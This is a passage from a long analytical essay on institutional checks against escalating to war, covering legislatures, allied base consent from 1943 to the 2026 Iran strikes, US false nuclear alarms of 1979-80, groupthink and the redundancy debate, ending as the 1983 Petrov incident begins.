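Israel's parliament, the Knesset, has agreed to let fewer people decide to go to war. The country's Basic Law on the government, which has constitutional status, used to require a decision by the full cabinet. The government had to notify the Knesset but did not need its consent. In April 2018 the Knesset voted by 62 to 41 to let the smaller security cabinet decide instead, and to let the prime minister and defence minister decide alone in extreme circumstances.

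Supporters said that a large cabinet was slow and prone to leaks. This is a serious concern for a country whose wars often begin with little warning. In October 2023, the security cabinet approved going to war on the night of Hamas's attack. Critics of the two-person rule pointed out that Israeli prime ministers have often served as their own defence ministers. The Knesset removed that rule within months but kept the security cabinet's new role. Had the rule still been in force when Prime Minister Netanyahu took over the defence ministry in November 2018, it might have left the decision to him alone.

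The security cabinet can still be a real check. Its members often lead parties that the prime minister needs for his majority, so they can threaten to bring down the government, which an American defense secretary cannot do. But they all belong to the government that wants the war, and the opposition has no vote.

### Timing, law and money

Only the British vote kept forces out of a war, although it was not legally binding and the American resolution may have been. The main difference was timing. When the Commons voted, no troops were in danger and Cameron had only to do nothing to comply. By June 2026, Trump could argue that Congress was weakening his position in the middle of negotiations. A prime minister also depends on the Commons to stay in office, whereas a president serves a fixed term.

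A legislature's power to bind the leader matters more once a war has begun, because the leader has already shown that he wants to fight. Congress's strongest power at that stage is its control of money, since the president must keep requesting more. But this power works slowly, because forces can fight for months with munitions that Congress paid for years earlier.

None of these powers is much use in a crisis that lasts only hours. Just Security examined nearly 40 American operations that presidents had reported as defensive or as rescues, and 30 were over within a day or two, before the 48-hour report was due. Most were evacuations and other small missions, but a nuclear strike could be over even sooner. Even a quick vote can take days, as when the Commons voted eight days after the attack on Ghouta.

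Leaders can consult a few senior legislators faster than the whole legislature, as Eisenhower's government did over Indochina in April 1954. But legislators are not always more cautious than the president. On 22 October 1962, Kennedy told congressional leaders about the blockade of Cuba roughly two hours before he announced it. Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright argued for an invasion instead. If Kennedy had needed their consent, they might have refused to approve the blockade in order to press for an invasion.

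Trump considered attacking Iran for weeks. Congress could have voted in that time, though a vote would have made the attack less of a surprise. The first half of premise 4 describes his decision accurately, but mainly because American law makes it so easy for a president not to ask Congress.

Congress could change this by writing the rule before the next crisis. Just Security recommends two bills, both first introduced in 2021, that would automatically cut off money for any offensive operation Congress had not authorised. The president could still respond to a sudden attack, but the money would generally stop after 20 days unless Congress agreed to continue. A president would probably veto such a bill, so its supporters would need either a two-thirds vote in both houses to enact it or a president willing to give up some power.

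## When allies must be asked

The second half of premise 4, that governments inform or consult their allies but seldom ask for their consent, is broadly true of the decision to go to war. But an attacker often does have to ask when it wants to use something an ally controls, such as an airfield, a weapon or a brigade. In February 2026 Britain refused to let American bombers use its bases for the first strikes on Iran, and the strikes went ahead without the bases.

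### What an ally can hold

At a minimum, an ally can expect notice that an operation is about to start or has just started. Consultation gives it a chance to object beforehand. An ally with useful territory can close its bases, ports and airspace to the operation. Under joint control, a weapon cannot be fired unless both governments act. Allies have the most control over their own troops, because hardly any government gives up the right to withdraw its soldiers, even when it places them under a foreign general.

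An ally's firm right to refuse to take part may have very little effect. A country with full control over its forces can withdraw its forty engineers from a coalition, but the war will probably continue without them. A close ally with no formal rights may have more influence if the president expects to need its help next month.

### How Britain lost its veto on the bomb

Britain once had a stronger right than any of these. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else "without each other's consent". The clause, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), applied to any target and any base. When the Americans told British officials in 1945 that they meant to use the bomb on Japan, the British did not object. It is debatable whether an objection would have changed anything, according to *No Annihilation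 Without Representation*, a history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use.

After the war, two influential American senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, pressed their government to get rid of the clause that gave Britain a veto. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada adopted a new arrangement on atomic energy that voided nearly all their earlier agreements, including the one that contained this clause. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, quotes Robert Lovett, then a senior State Department official, calling the end of the British veto one of the main reasons for the new arrangement.

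Six months later, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, American B-29 bombers arrived in eastern England. The British government called this a visit for "goodwill and training purposes", but the Americans never left. Duke, in *United States Defence Bases in the United Kingdom*, traces how American plans for war with the Soviet Union came to depend on British runways. That dependence gave Britain a new way to claim a say in nuclear decisions. Britain also had more reason to want one, because the Soviet Union would probably respond to any attack from those runways by striking Britain.

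### Attlee's visit to Truman

On 30 November 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, President Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb had always been under active consideration. Within a day, more than a hundred British members of Parliament signed a protest, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee announced that he would fly to Washington.

After speaking with Attlee alone on 7 December, Truman told both delegations that he would not consider using the atomic bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman replied that a man's word "wasn't made any better by writing it down", according to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large* (1950).

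Truman's advisers were horrified that he had promised to consult Britain before using the atomic bomb. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later said that Attlee had achieved a promise and "we had to unachieve that". The joint statement issued the next day expressed only Truman's desire to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their own files. Back in London, Attlee told his cabinet that Truman had promised to consult Britain except in an extreme emergency, such as an atomic attack on the United States.

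Acheson's main practical objection was that a president under attack would have no time to cable allies for agreement. On the last morning of Attlee's visit, Lovett, by then at the Pentagon, told Acheson that radar had apparently picked up approaching aircraft. Acheson advised him to tell Attlee but not to suggest any course of action. The aircraft turned out to be geese before anyone had told Attlee.

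Acheson was right that there might be no time to consult, but Attlee had already made an exception for that case. In March 1953 Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told American officials that the United States would naturally feel free to answer a surprise atomic attack without asking anyone. He wanted Britain to have a say only if the United States took the initiative. Canadian officials would similarly waive consultation on the use of their bases and airspace if the Soviet Union attacked North America or a NATO member, but they would not give blanket permission for wars elsewhere. These allies mostly wanted a check on first use, when delay does the least harm. The members of Congress who now want to limit the president's sole authority mostly want the same check.

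### "A matter for joint decision"

British ministers remained uneasy after Attlee's visit. In January 1951 their ambassador in Washington, Oliver Franks, said that the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, did not want the American ambassador telephoning one night to say, "Our planes are taking off in five minutes, do you mind?"

In October 1951 the American and British governments agreed that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", which they would make according to the situation they faced. Truman and Churchill published the agreed wording the following January.

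The wording does not settle what happens if the governments disagree. If a decision must be joint, either side ought to be able to block it, and in private American officials seem to have accepted this. In a paper prepared for the talks with Churchill, they recognised that the United States could not use the bases in a war without British consent. The National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) also refers to governments "whose consent is required" before atomic strikes from their bases. But Acheson told a secret congressional committee that the published statement was not an agreement in the international political sense, and James Schlesinger, a defense secretary in the 1970s, told Duke in 1984 that nobody had intended a veto.

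Both governments had reasons to leave the understanding vague. The president did not have to admit that a foreign government could overrule him, and the prime minister could tell voters that Britain controlled its own bases. Harold Macmillan told Parliament that the understanding "depended upon no formal document", and he preferred it to a long legal treaty (Hansard, 1957). He later said in a written answer that it was not limited to nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1960).

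Under the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), the two leaders would speak personally to reach a joint decision before American or British nuclear forces attacked from Britain. On warning of an attack, however, American bombers could take off and fly towards their targets, as long as they did not pass a set line without further orders. The United States also kept the right to move its aircraft out of Britain. In 1965 the governments extended the understanding to more American forces, but only those based in Britain or in British territorial waters. An American missile submarine could therefore sail from Scotland beyond those waters and fire without a joint decision.

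Britain had regained some of what it lost in 1948, but its right to be consulted now depended on where the bomb was launched from. In 1953 Eden asked President Eisenhower to promise to consult Britain before using the bomb from anywhere. Eisenhower refused, saying he supposed Britain also wanted him to consult before he "dropped a blockbuster", a large conventional bomb.

### Cuba in 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the NATO allies mostly learned of American decisions after Kennedy had made them. He sent Dean Acheson to Paris to brief President Charles de Gaulle, who asked whether he was being consulted or informed. Acheson said he was being informed, and de Gaulle supported Kennedy anyway. The Organization of American States voted to approve the blockade, but only the day after Kennedy announced it.

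Canada had some control over its own forces during the Cuban missile crisis. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker delayed raising their alert level for two days, although his defence minister quietly prepared many of them in the meantime. Kennedy did not even tell Turkey about his secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from its territory.

### The nuclear alert of 1973

The alert of October 1973 was a more direct test of the joint-decision formula, because it involved American forces in Britain. Egypt and Syria were losing a war with Israel when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent a letter threatening to intervene. Late on 24 October senior American officials met at the White House and put conventional and nuclear forces worldwide on alert at the level called DEFCON 3.

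Duke writes that Lord Cromer, the British ambassador, heard of this at 1.03 a.m. Washington time, about an hour after the preliminary decision. Other European countries with American bases got even less notice. National Security Archive documents record their complaints at tense meetings of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body.

The Americans had not strictly broken their word, because an alert is arguably not a "use" of a base, and in 1960 the defense secretary had promised only to notify his British counterpart of one. But an opponent may mistake an alert for preparation to attack, which can raise the risk of war before any aircraft takes off. Britain would have shared that risk without having a say in the decision to go on alert.

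Schlesinger, who took part in the meeting, later admitted that there had been time to consult. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that there was no middle position between an alert and no alert, and that the United States could not have accepted an ally's judgement that differed from its own. If so, an extra hour of consultation would have changed very little.

The Europeans responded with the powers they did have. West Germany refused to let the United States ship weapons to Israel from depots on its territory. Spain's agreement with the United States required the consent of both countries, and Spain did not accept that the alert applied to American forces there.

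### NATO's guidelines and the second key

Under NATO's founding treaty, members consult when one of them feels threatened, but none has to ask the others before using a particular weapon. In Athens in May 1962, the allies agreed on guidelines for three situations. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, there would be hardly any chance to consult. If it launched a large conventional attack, the allies expected to consult. After a smaller attack that conventional forces could not stop, any decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the North Atlantic Council.

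The allies later agreed to give "special weight" to the countries most affected. These included the countries where the weapons would land, those they would come from, and those supplying the warheads or the means of delivery. None of this gave any country a veto. Donald Rumsfeld, the American ambassador to NATO, told a meeting in 1974 that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view.

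By the 1980s, a NATO commander who wanted to use nuclear weapons would have sent a request to all the member governments and to the council. If time allowed, the governments would have given their opinions to the United States and Britain, which would then have decided whether their own weapons could be used. NATO's exercises suggest how this might have worked in a war. During a 1968 exercise, a participant noticed staff officers taking care to make the military situation sound desperate enough for political leaders to approve their requests. After a 1977 exercise, American observers complained that players tended to skip the difficult task of getting 15 countries to agree to fight.

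Joint control let some allies block the use of certain American nuclear weapons. From the late 1950s, the United States stored nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in war. Under a dual-key arrangement, the Americans controlled the warhead and the ally operated the missile or aircraft, so either government could prevent the weapon's use. But the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons that the ally could not block. NATO now says that a mission with the American bombs stored in Europe needs the approval of its Nuclear Planning Group, but this does not restrict the president's use of other American weapons.

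Many European governments did not want too strong a veto over nuclear strikes. A veto might protect them from a reckless American president, but it could also encourage a Soviet attack by making NATO look unable to respond. West Germany had a particular reason to dislike long consultations, because its territory would be the battlefield while the allies talked. In the 1950s, some Danish officials worried that if voters knew Denmark could influence a nuclear decision, they would press the government to say no.

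In 1983 Margaret Thatcher's government considered asking for a dual key on American cruise missiles in Britain. It decided not to, partly because asking would imply that Britain had lost confidence in the United States. But the missiles were supposed to leave their bases before being fired, and moving them would require help from the British authorities. A US Senate report of 1985 said this gave host governments an "effective potential veto". The veto was not absolute, because the missiles could still have been fired from inside their bases.

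### Indochina, 1954

In the spring of 1954, communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in northern Vietnam, and France asked the United States for help. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured a large air strike. Most of the other chiefs opposed him. The most determined was General Matthew Ridgway of the army, who doubted that bombing would be enough. His staff estimated that if France withdrew, the United States would need the equivalent of seven divisions to win, or 12 if China joined the war.

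On 3 April Radford and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked congressional leaders to support a resolution allowing force. The legislators did not want to fight almost alone, as they felt the country had done in Korea, and asked for allied commitments first, above all from Britain. President Eisenhower took much the same position. He would intervene only if Congress approved, the United States acted as part of a coalition, and France promised real independence to the countries of Indochina.

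Eden and Churchill declined to join before an international conference on the war had met in Geneva. They thought an air strike would not save the garrison and might bring in China. Churchill told his ministers that the Americans were asking Britain to "assist in misleading Congress into approving a military operation" that would not work. On 29 April Harold Stassen, who ran the American foreign aid programme, argued for intervening even without the British, but Eisenhower rejected this. The garrison fell on 7 May without American intervention.

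Britain had no legal right to prevent the intervention. Its refusal mattered because Eisenhower had made allied participation a condition, which he could have dropped at any time. Historians still disagree about whether he seriously wanted to intervene or set terms he expected nobody to meet. Ridgway and Congress also gave him reasons to stay out. Britain probably contributed to his restraint, but he might not have gone to war even if Churchill had agreed.

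Jones finds a similar pattern in the nuclear discussions of these years. The Americans wanted to decide alone, but they knew they would need allies in a general war, and this gave British opinions some weight.

### Pristina, 1999

In June 1999, as NATO troops prepared to enter Kosovo after a bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, about 200 Russian soldiers drove from Bosnia and reached Pristina airport before them. General Wesley Clark, the American commander of NATO forces in Europe, feared that Russia would fly in reinforcements and take over part of the province, so he wanted NATO troops to block the runways.

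Mike Jackson, the British general in charge of the force entering Kosovo, refused, telling Clark that he was not going to start the Third World War for him. Jackson then contacted General Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces, who agreed with him. Guthrie spoke to the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs, who also had doubts, and the American government did not insist.

Clark's concern about reinforcements was reasonable, but Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria stopped them more safely by refusing to let Russian transport aircraft cross their airspace. The small force at the airport soon ran short of supplies, and Russia later agreed to take part in the peacekeeping mission.

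Jackson was under Clark's command, but his soldiers still belonged to the British government, so he could do more than delay. An American officer refusing an American president could probably only have delayed. But Britain controlled only its own troops. If Washington had strongly supported Clark, he might have found another country's soldiers to block the runways.

### Restraining South Korea, 2010

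On 23 November 2010 North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korean forces fired back with artillery, and the government considered a larger response. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, later wrote in his memoirs that South Korea's original plans involved aircraft as well as artillery and seemed disproportionately aggressive. He, President Obama and other senior officials spent several days calling their South Korean counterparts to keep the conflict from escalating, and South Korea did not bomb the North.

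An American general would command the two countries' combined forces in a full-scale war, but South Korea had controlled its own troops in peacetime since 1994 and did not formally need American consent to send its aircraft. Still, it could hardly ignore the ally it would rely on if North Korea struck back. Gates may overstate how much the telephone calls achieved, since South Korea's leaders had their own reasons to avoid a war so close to Seoul.

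### The bases in the 2026 Iran war

President Trump's planned attack on Iran tested the joint-decision formula more clearly than the 1973 alert had. The Times reported on 19 February that Britain had not agreed to let the United States use two bases, Fairford in Gloucestershire and Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean. TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role* explained how this could hamper American bombers. Diego Garcia is about 2,300 miles from Iran's eastern border, and Fairford is about 2,500 miles from its western border. Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, where the B-2 stealth bombers are based, is about 6,500 miles away.

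American bombers could still reach Iran without British bases. In June 2025, B-2s had flown from Missouri to bomb Iranian nuclear sites and returned without using one. But that operation lasted only one night. In a campaign of several weeks, longer flights would limit how often each aircraft could attack and put more strain on the crews.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Britain would not go to war without a legal basis. His government was reportedly worried that a country that knowingly helps with an unlawful attack shares responsibility for it. But Britain may not have been trying to stop the war. An analyst in RUSI's *Wary of wider conflict, European allies stress they didn’t join Iran strikes* (2026) noted that Britain was careful not to criticise the United States, and thought it would ultimately have liked to see the Iranian government go.

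The attack began on 28 February without the use of the British bases. Iran retaliated against several Gulf states that had not joined the attack. On 1 March Starmer allowed American forces to use the bases, but only to destroy Iranian missiles and drones that threatened countries previously outside the war. Britain would not let them fly from there to protect Israel or even American forces in the region.

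Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) questions whether anyone could keep to the distinction between defensive strikes and others. The same missile site might have fired at Israel one day and Kuwait the next, and Iran would have no way to tell which American strikes Britain considered defensive. Britain's permission could also help the wider campaign, because aircraft based elsewhere would not need to attack a site that bombers from Fairford had destroyed.

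Refusing harmed Britain's relations with Trump. He repeatedly insulted Starmer, and according to The Times he had already withdrawn support for a British agreement about the future of Diego Garcia because of the dispute. The decision was easier to defend at home, since 59 per cent of British voters opposed the war. But Chatham House's *Starmer’s handling of Trump and Iran reflects public opinion* (2026) describes gradual concessions after the initial refusal, and finds little sign that Britain could influence how the war developed.

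Spain spoke out in defence of international law and refused to let the United States attack from bases on its territory. The Gulf states that host American forces insisted they had not allowed any attacks from their soil, and several had tried to talk Washington out of the war. Iran had declared every base of the "hostile forces" in the region a legitimate target, and struck Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Iraq. A host country can therefore refuse to take part and still be attacked in retaliation.

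The British refusal helps to settle the old argument about "joint decision". For the first strikes, the United States treated the bases as unavailable without British consent. But the formula gave Britain no power to stop American aircraft from flying out of Missouri.

### When a refusal is enough

Britain had a firmer right to refuse in 2026 than in 1954, but much less effect on the outcome. The US president in 1954 had serious doubts and did not want to fight without allies. The president in 2026 wanted to attack, had Israel as a partner and could manage without British runways.

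An ally's refusal is most likely to prevent an escalation when the attacker has no quick substitute for what the ally controls, or when the attacker's leader is looking for a reason to hold back. Otherwise it tends to change only how the attack happens. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament narrowly failed to approve letting American troops cross into northern Iraq. The United States lost its planned northern front but invaded from Kuwait less than three weeks later.

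An ally's refusal can still matter if it only makes an operation harder. A government that has to use fewer aircraft or find another route might put off a marginal operation, and the delay might give diplomacy a chance. But such a refusal is a much weaker check than a veto, and it may do little to stop a leader who has already accepted the risks of a war.

Allies have the least control over the most dangerous weapons. In the late 1940s American bombers needed bases close to the Soviet Union, so British consent was very valuable. Today a president can order a nuclear attack from American silos or from submarines at sea without using anyone else's territory, and even a British prime minister with the right to close the base at Fairford could not stop it.

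Premise 4 is therefore largely right that governments do not ask allies to consent to the war itself, but it needs a qualification because they often have to ask before using an ally's territory, weapons or troops.

### Allies who want more war

Allies may also want to escalate when the other government would rather not. Prime Minister Netanyahu argued for the attack on Iran in February 2026, and in October 1962 Fidel Castro urged a far more drastic response to an American invasion than Khrushchev was willing to consider. With a veto over his ally's decisions, either leader could have blocked a compromise.

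An ally can sometimes obstruct peace without a formal veto. In June 1953 negotiators were close to an armistice in Korea, but South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, opposed any settlement that left the country divided. Although his army was under American command, his guards obeyed when he ordered them to release about 27,000 North Korean prisoners, whose fate had been one of the hardest issues in the talks. China launched another offensive, and the fighting continued until 27 July. Rhee never signed the armistice, but he agreed not to obstruct it after the United States promised a defence treaty and more aid.

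## Why several checks can fail together

Advisers, officers, legislatures and allies all sometimes fail to stop an escalation. Premise 5 holds that they tend to fail together.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose that a bad order, such as an order to retaliate for an attack that has not happened, must get past n checks, and that any one of them could stop it. Check i misses the order with probability fᵢ. With probability c, a common cause defeats every check at once. The order then passes with probability

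P = c + (1 − c) × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)

The first term is the chance of the common cause. The rest is the chance that the common cause is absent but every check fails anyway.

Suppose three checks each fail 10 per cent of the time, and c is the chance that a common cause defeats all of them at once. If c is zero, they let through only 0.1 per cent of bad orders. If c is 5 per cent, they let through about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times as many. Adding a similar fourth check would lower that figure only to 5.0 per cent, while halving c would lower it to 2.6 per cent. If 20 bad orders arose over several decades, the chance of at least one getting through would be 2 per cent with independent checks and about 65 per cent with the common cause.

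Extra checks also block more sound orders. If each of the three wrongly blocks 10 per cent of sound orders, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A fourth such check would raise this to 34 per cent. These mistakes do the most harm when the order is for retaliation, because a government may have no second chance to give it.

These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured f or c for decisions about war. The formula is also simplified, since a real common cause may defeat two checks and leave a third working. More importantly, it treats every check as a veto point. An adviser fails as a check when the president overrules a sound objection, so an adviser's f is close to 1 if the president is determined. Counting advisers as vetoes makes the system look much safer than it is.

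### A shared false warning

On 9 November 1979, screens at the warning organisation NORAD showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the warning also appeared at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command center and the alternate command center. Operators therefore could not easily dismiss it as a local fault. Bomber crews went to their planes, missile crews went on heightened alert and at least ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

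Four command posts showed the same false warning, so they seemed to confirm the attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software for simulating an attack had somehow got into NORAD's live warning display. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. They had previously asked for a separate testing computer but had not received the money.

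A different fault caused two more alarms the following June. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the one on 3 June. At about 2.26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed an attack by land-based missiles. Some minutes later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

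The fault was in a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack report, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The numbers didn't look like a real attack, the posts were seeing different data, and the sensors had detected no missiles. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites, and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD, and the faulty chip could not affect the direct lines. Satellites and radars also detect missiles in different ways, so a natural event that fools one is less likely to fool the other.

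It still took the military about half an hour to end the alert. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed the sequence from declassified papers. By 2.40 NORAD had judged the information false, but nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officials. An airborne command post then took off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater say the officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous and thinks the operators were following their checklists.

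On 6 June, the false warnings returned while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon ended its conference. Podvig attributes this caution to the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, which had shaped both the procedures and the judgement of the people following them.

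No single person was the last barrier to nuclear war in June 1980. The duty controller raised the alert, and officers at several posts rejected the warning. Using nuclear weapons would have required a missile attack conference with the president and an order from him. Nobody had ever convened one of these conferences. Hart and Goldwater therefore deny that the country was close to nuclear war.

The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, was more worried. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Both assessments may be right, because American safeguards could not control the Soviet response to an American alert. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether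 Soviet officers might see an American alert and start a chain reaction, a Pentagon official said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Lack of time

On 3 October 1979, a radar on the west coast wrongly identified a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a missile from a submarine. The Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 4 a.m. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

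Such a short time would make several checks fail at once. Even a president willing to listen could not ask Congress, telephone allies or wait for a legal opinion. Any people who joined the call would have to rely on the same first reports.

Brzezinski himself once nearly woke the president. According to Robert Gates's memoirs, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviets had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski wanted confirmation before he called Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Odom called back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Podvig connects it with 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better.

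Brzezinski had decided only to wait for confirmation, and Carter would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. But Brzezinski was already convinced that the country had to hit back. If the last call had come two minutes later, Carter would have heard about the attack from an adviser who believed it was real, and would have had very little time to find out that it wasn't.

Military plans can make checks more likely to fail together. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that earlier safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was really in progress, weakened in the late 1970s, when the United States added the option of launching under attack to its war plans.

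### Deference to rank

Some evidence on deference comes from hospitals and cockpits, where mistakes are common enough to study. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone 22 nurses and tell each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one went to give it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug that nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to comply.

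In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board examined 37 serious airline accidents in which the crew had made mistakes. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge an error properly. The captain was usually flying, so the junior pilot was usually the one who needed to speak up.

Generals are used to arguing, so findings about nurses and co-pilots may not fully apply to them. But a military hierarchy is steeper than a hospital's, and people in it may have even less chance to consult someone outside it. The 1977 experiment suggests that a second person is a better check if they know the subject and can talk to others before acting.

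### Groupthink

Advisers of equal rank can also fail together. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), Irving Janis argued that members of a close group may value agreement so much that they stop examining their plans properly. They keep their doubts to themselves, pressure anyone who disagrees and take silence for consent. His best-known example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles in April 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, had written memos against the plan but later reproached himself for his silence in the meetings. Janis contrasted this with the missile crisis of 1962, which involved many of the same advisers.

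Janis chose cases whose endings he knew, which made it tempting to blame every bad result on bad discussion. Later tests partly support him. In 1987 Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth rated how American governments had made decisions in 19 crises after 1945. Poorer procedures tended to go with worse outcomes for American interests and more international conflict. But the three researchers relied on histories whose writers also knew how the crises had ended, and David Welch, a historian of the missile crisis, disputed their ratings.

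The causes of groupthink are less certain than its symptoms. In a 1977 laboratory study, Matie Flowers found that groups proposed fewer solutions when their leader stated a preference early and discouraged discussion, while the group's closeness made no clear difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues similarly found in 1992, using historians' accounts of real decisions, that faults in how the group worked predicted groupthink well, but cohesion and outside threat did not. Roderick Kramer went further in 1998, arguing from newly released records that Kennedy's political calculations explained the Bay of Pigs better than any wish for harmony.

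These findings give more weight to the leader's behaviour than Janis did. A president who announces early that he wants to attack may silence several advisers who would each have objected if asked alone. The same research suggests easy remedies, such as speaking last or staying away from the first meeting, but a leader who has already chosen war has little reason to use them.

### Advisers who already agree

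A leader can also reduce disagreement before the crisis by deciding whom to appoint. Suppose that half of all qualified people would object to a particular war. If a leader picked five of them at random, the chance that none of them would object would be one in 32. If he appointed only people who shared his view of the enemy, it could be almost certain that none would object, yet their agreement would still look like five separate opinions.

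Vladimir Putin's security council held a televised meeting on 21 February 2022, three days before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. Putin asked officials in turn whether to recognise two breakaway regions. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, first suggested giving the West one last chance. Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed annexing the regions instead of recognising them. Putin had chosen these officials and could dismiss them, so their unanimous support was weak evidence that he was right.

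Leaders need people they trust, and loyal appointees do not always agree with them, as President Trump's advisers showed before the attack on Iran. Choosing people for loyalty becomes more dangerous when it extends to those with the legal or practical power to obstruct an order, such as commanders and military lawyers. Trump's administration began replacing people in both groups in 2025.

### When a safeguard creates a new danger

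Governments often respond to a near miss by adding another safeguard. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued for decades that this can backfire. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article prompted by calls for more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he describes three ways this can happen. An extra component can cause a failure that defeats the others, as when one of the new guards is a thief. People may become careless because they expect somebody else to catch a mistake. They may also feel safer and take bigger risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of these mechanisms, including the first. A simulation can show that these mechanisms are possible, but not how often they occur at real nuclear sites.

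NORAD's line-check message is a real example. It was meant to ensure that warnings could get through, but it gave a faulty chip a way to produce false ones. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a more frightening case. The United States kept a nuclear-armed B-52 flying near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

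Sagan built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact unexpectedly and too quickly for people to intervene. On this view, an extra safeguard adds parts and possible interactions.

High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with remarkably few disasters. They found that several people watched the same task, trained constantly and reported mistakes. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. The extra people worked as checks because they had different views of the task and permission to interrupt it. La Porte replied to Sagan's book that his group had tried to explain unusually good performance and had never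 promised freedom from accidents.

The warning system's record partly supports each side. After November 1979 the Air Force built a separate site for testing software, and after June 1980 NORAD changed the format of the line-check message. NORAD also gave its staff a display of what they were sending, which they couldn't see before. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. These changes addressed the causes of the alarms, as a high-reliability theorist would hope. But officials had refused to pay for separate testing before the first failure, and in 1985 GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring.

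People can also learn much more easily on a carrier than in nuclear command. A deck crew lands aircraft every day and soon discovers its mistakes. Nobody has had practice in a real nuclear exchange, and secrecy keeps many people from learning about errors elsewhere in the system.

### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that received these reports. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

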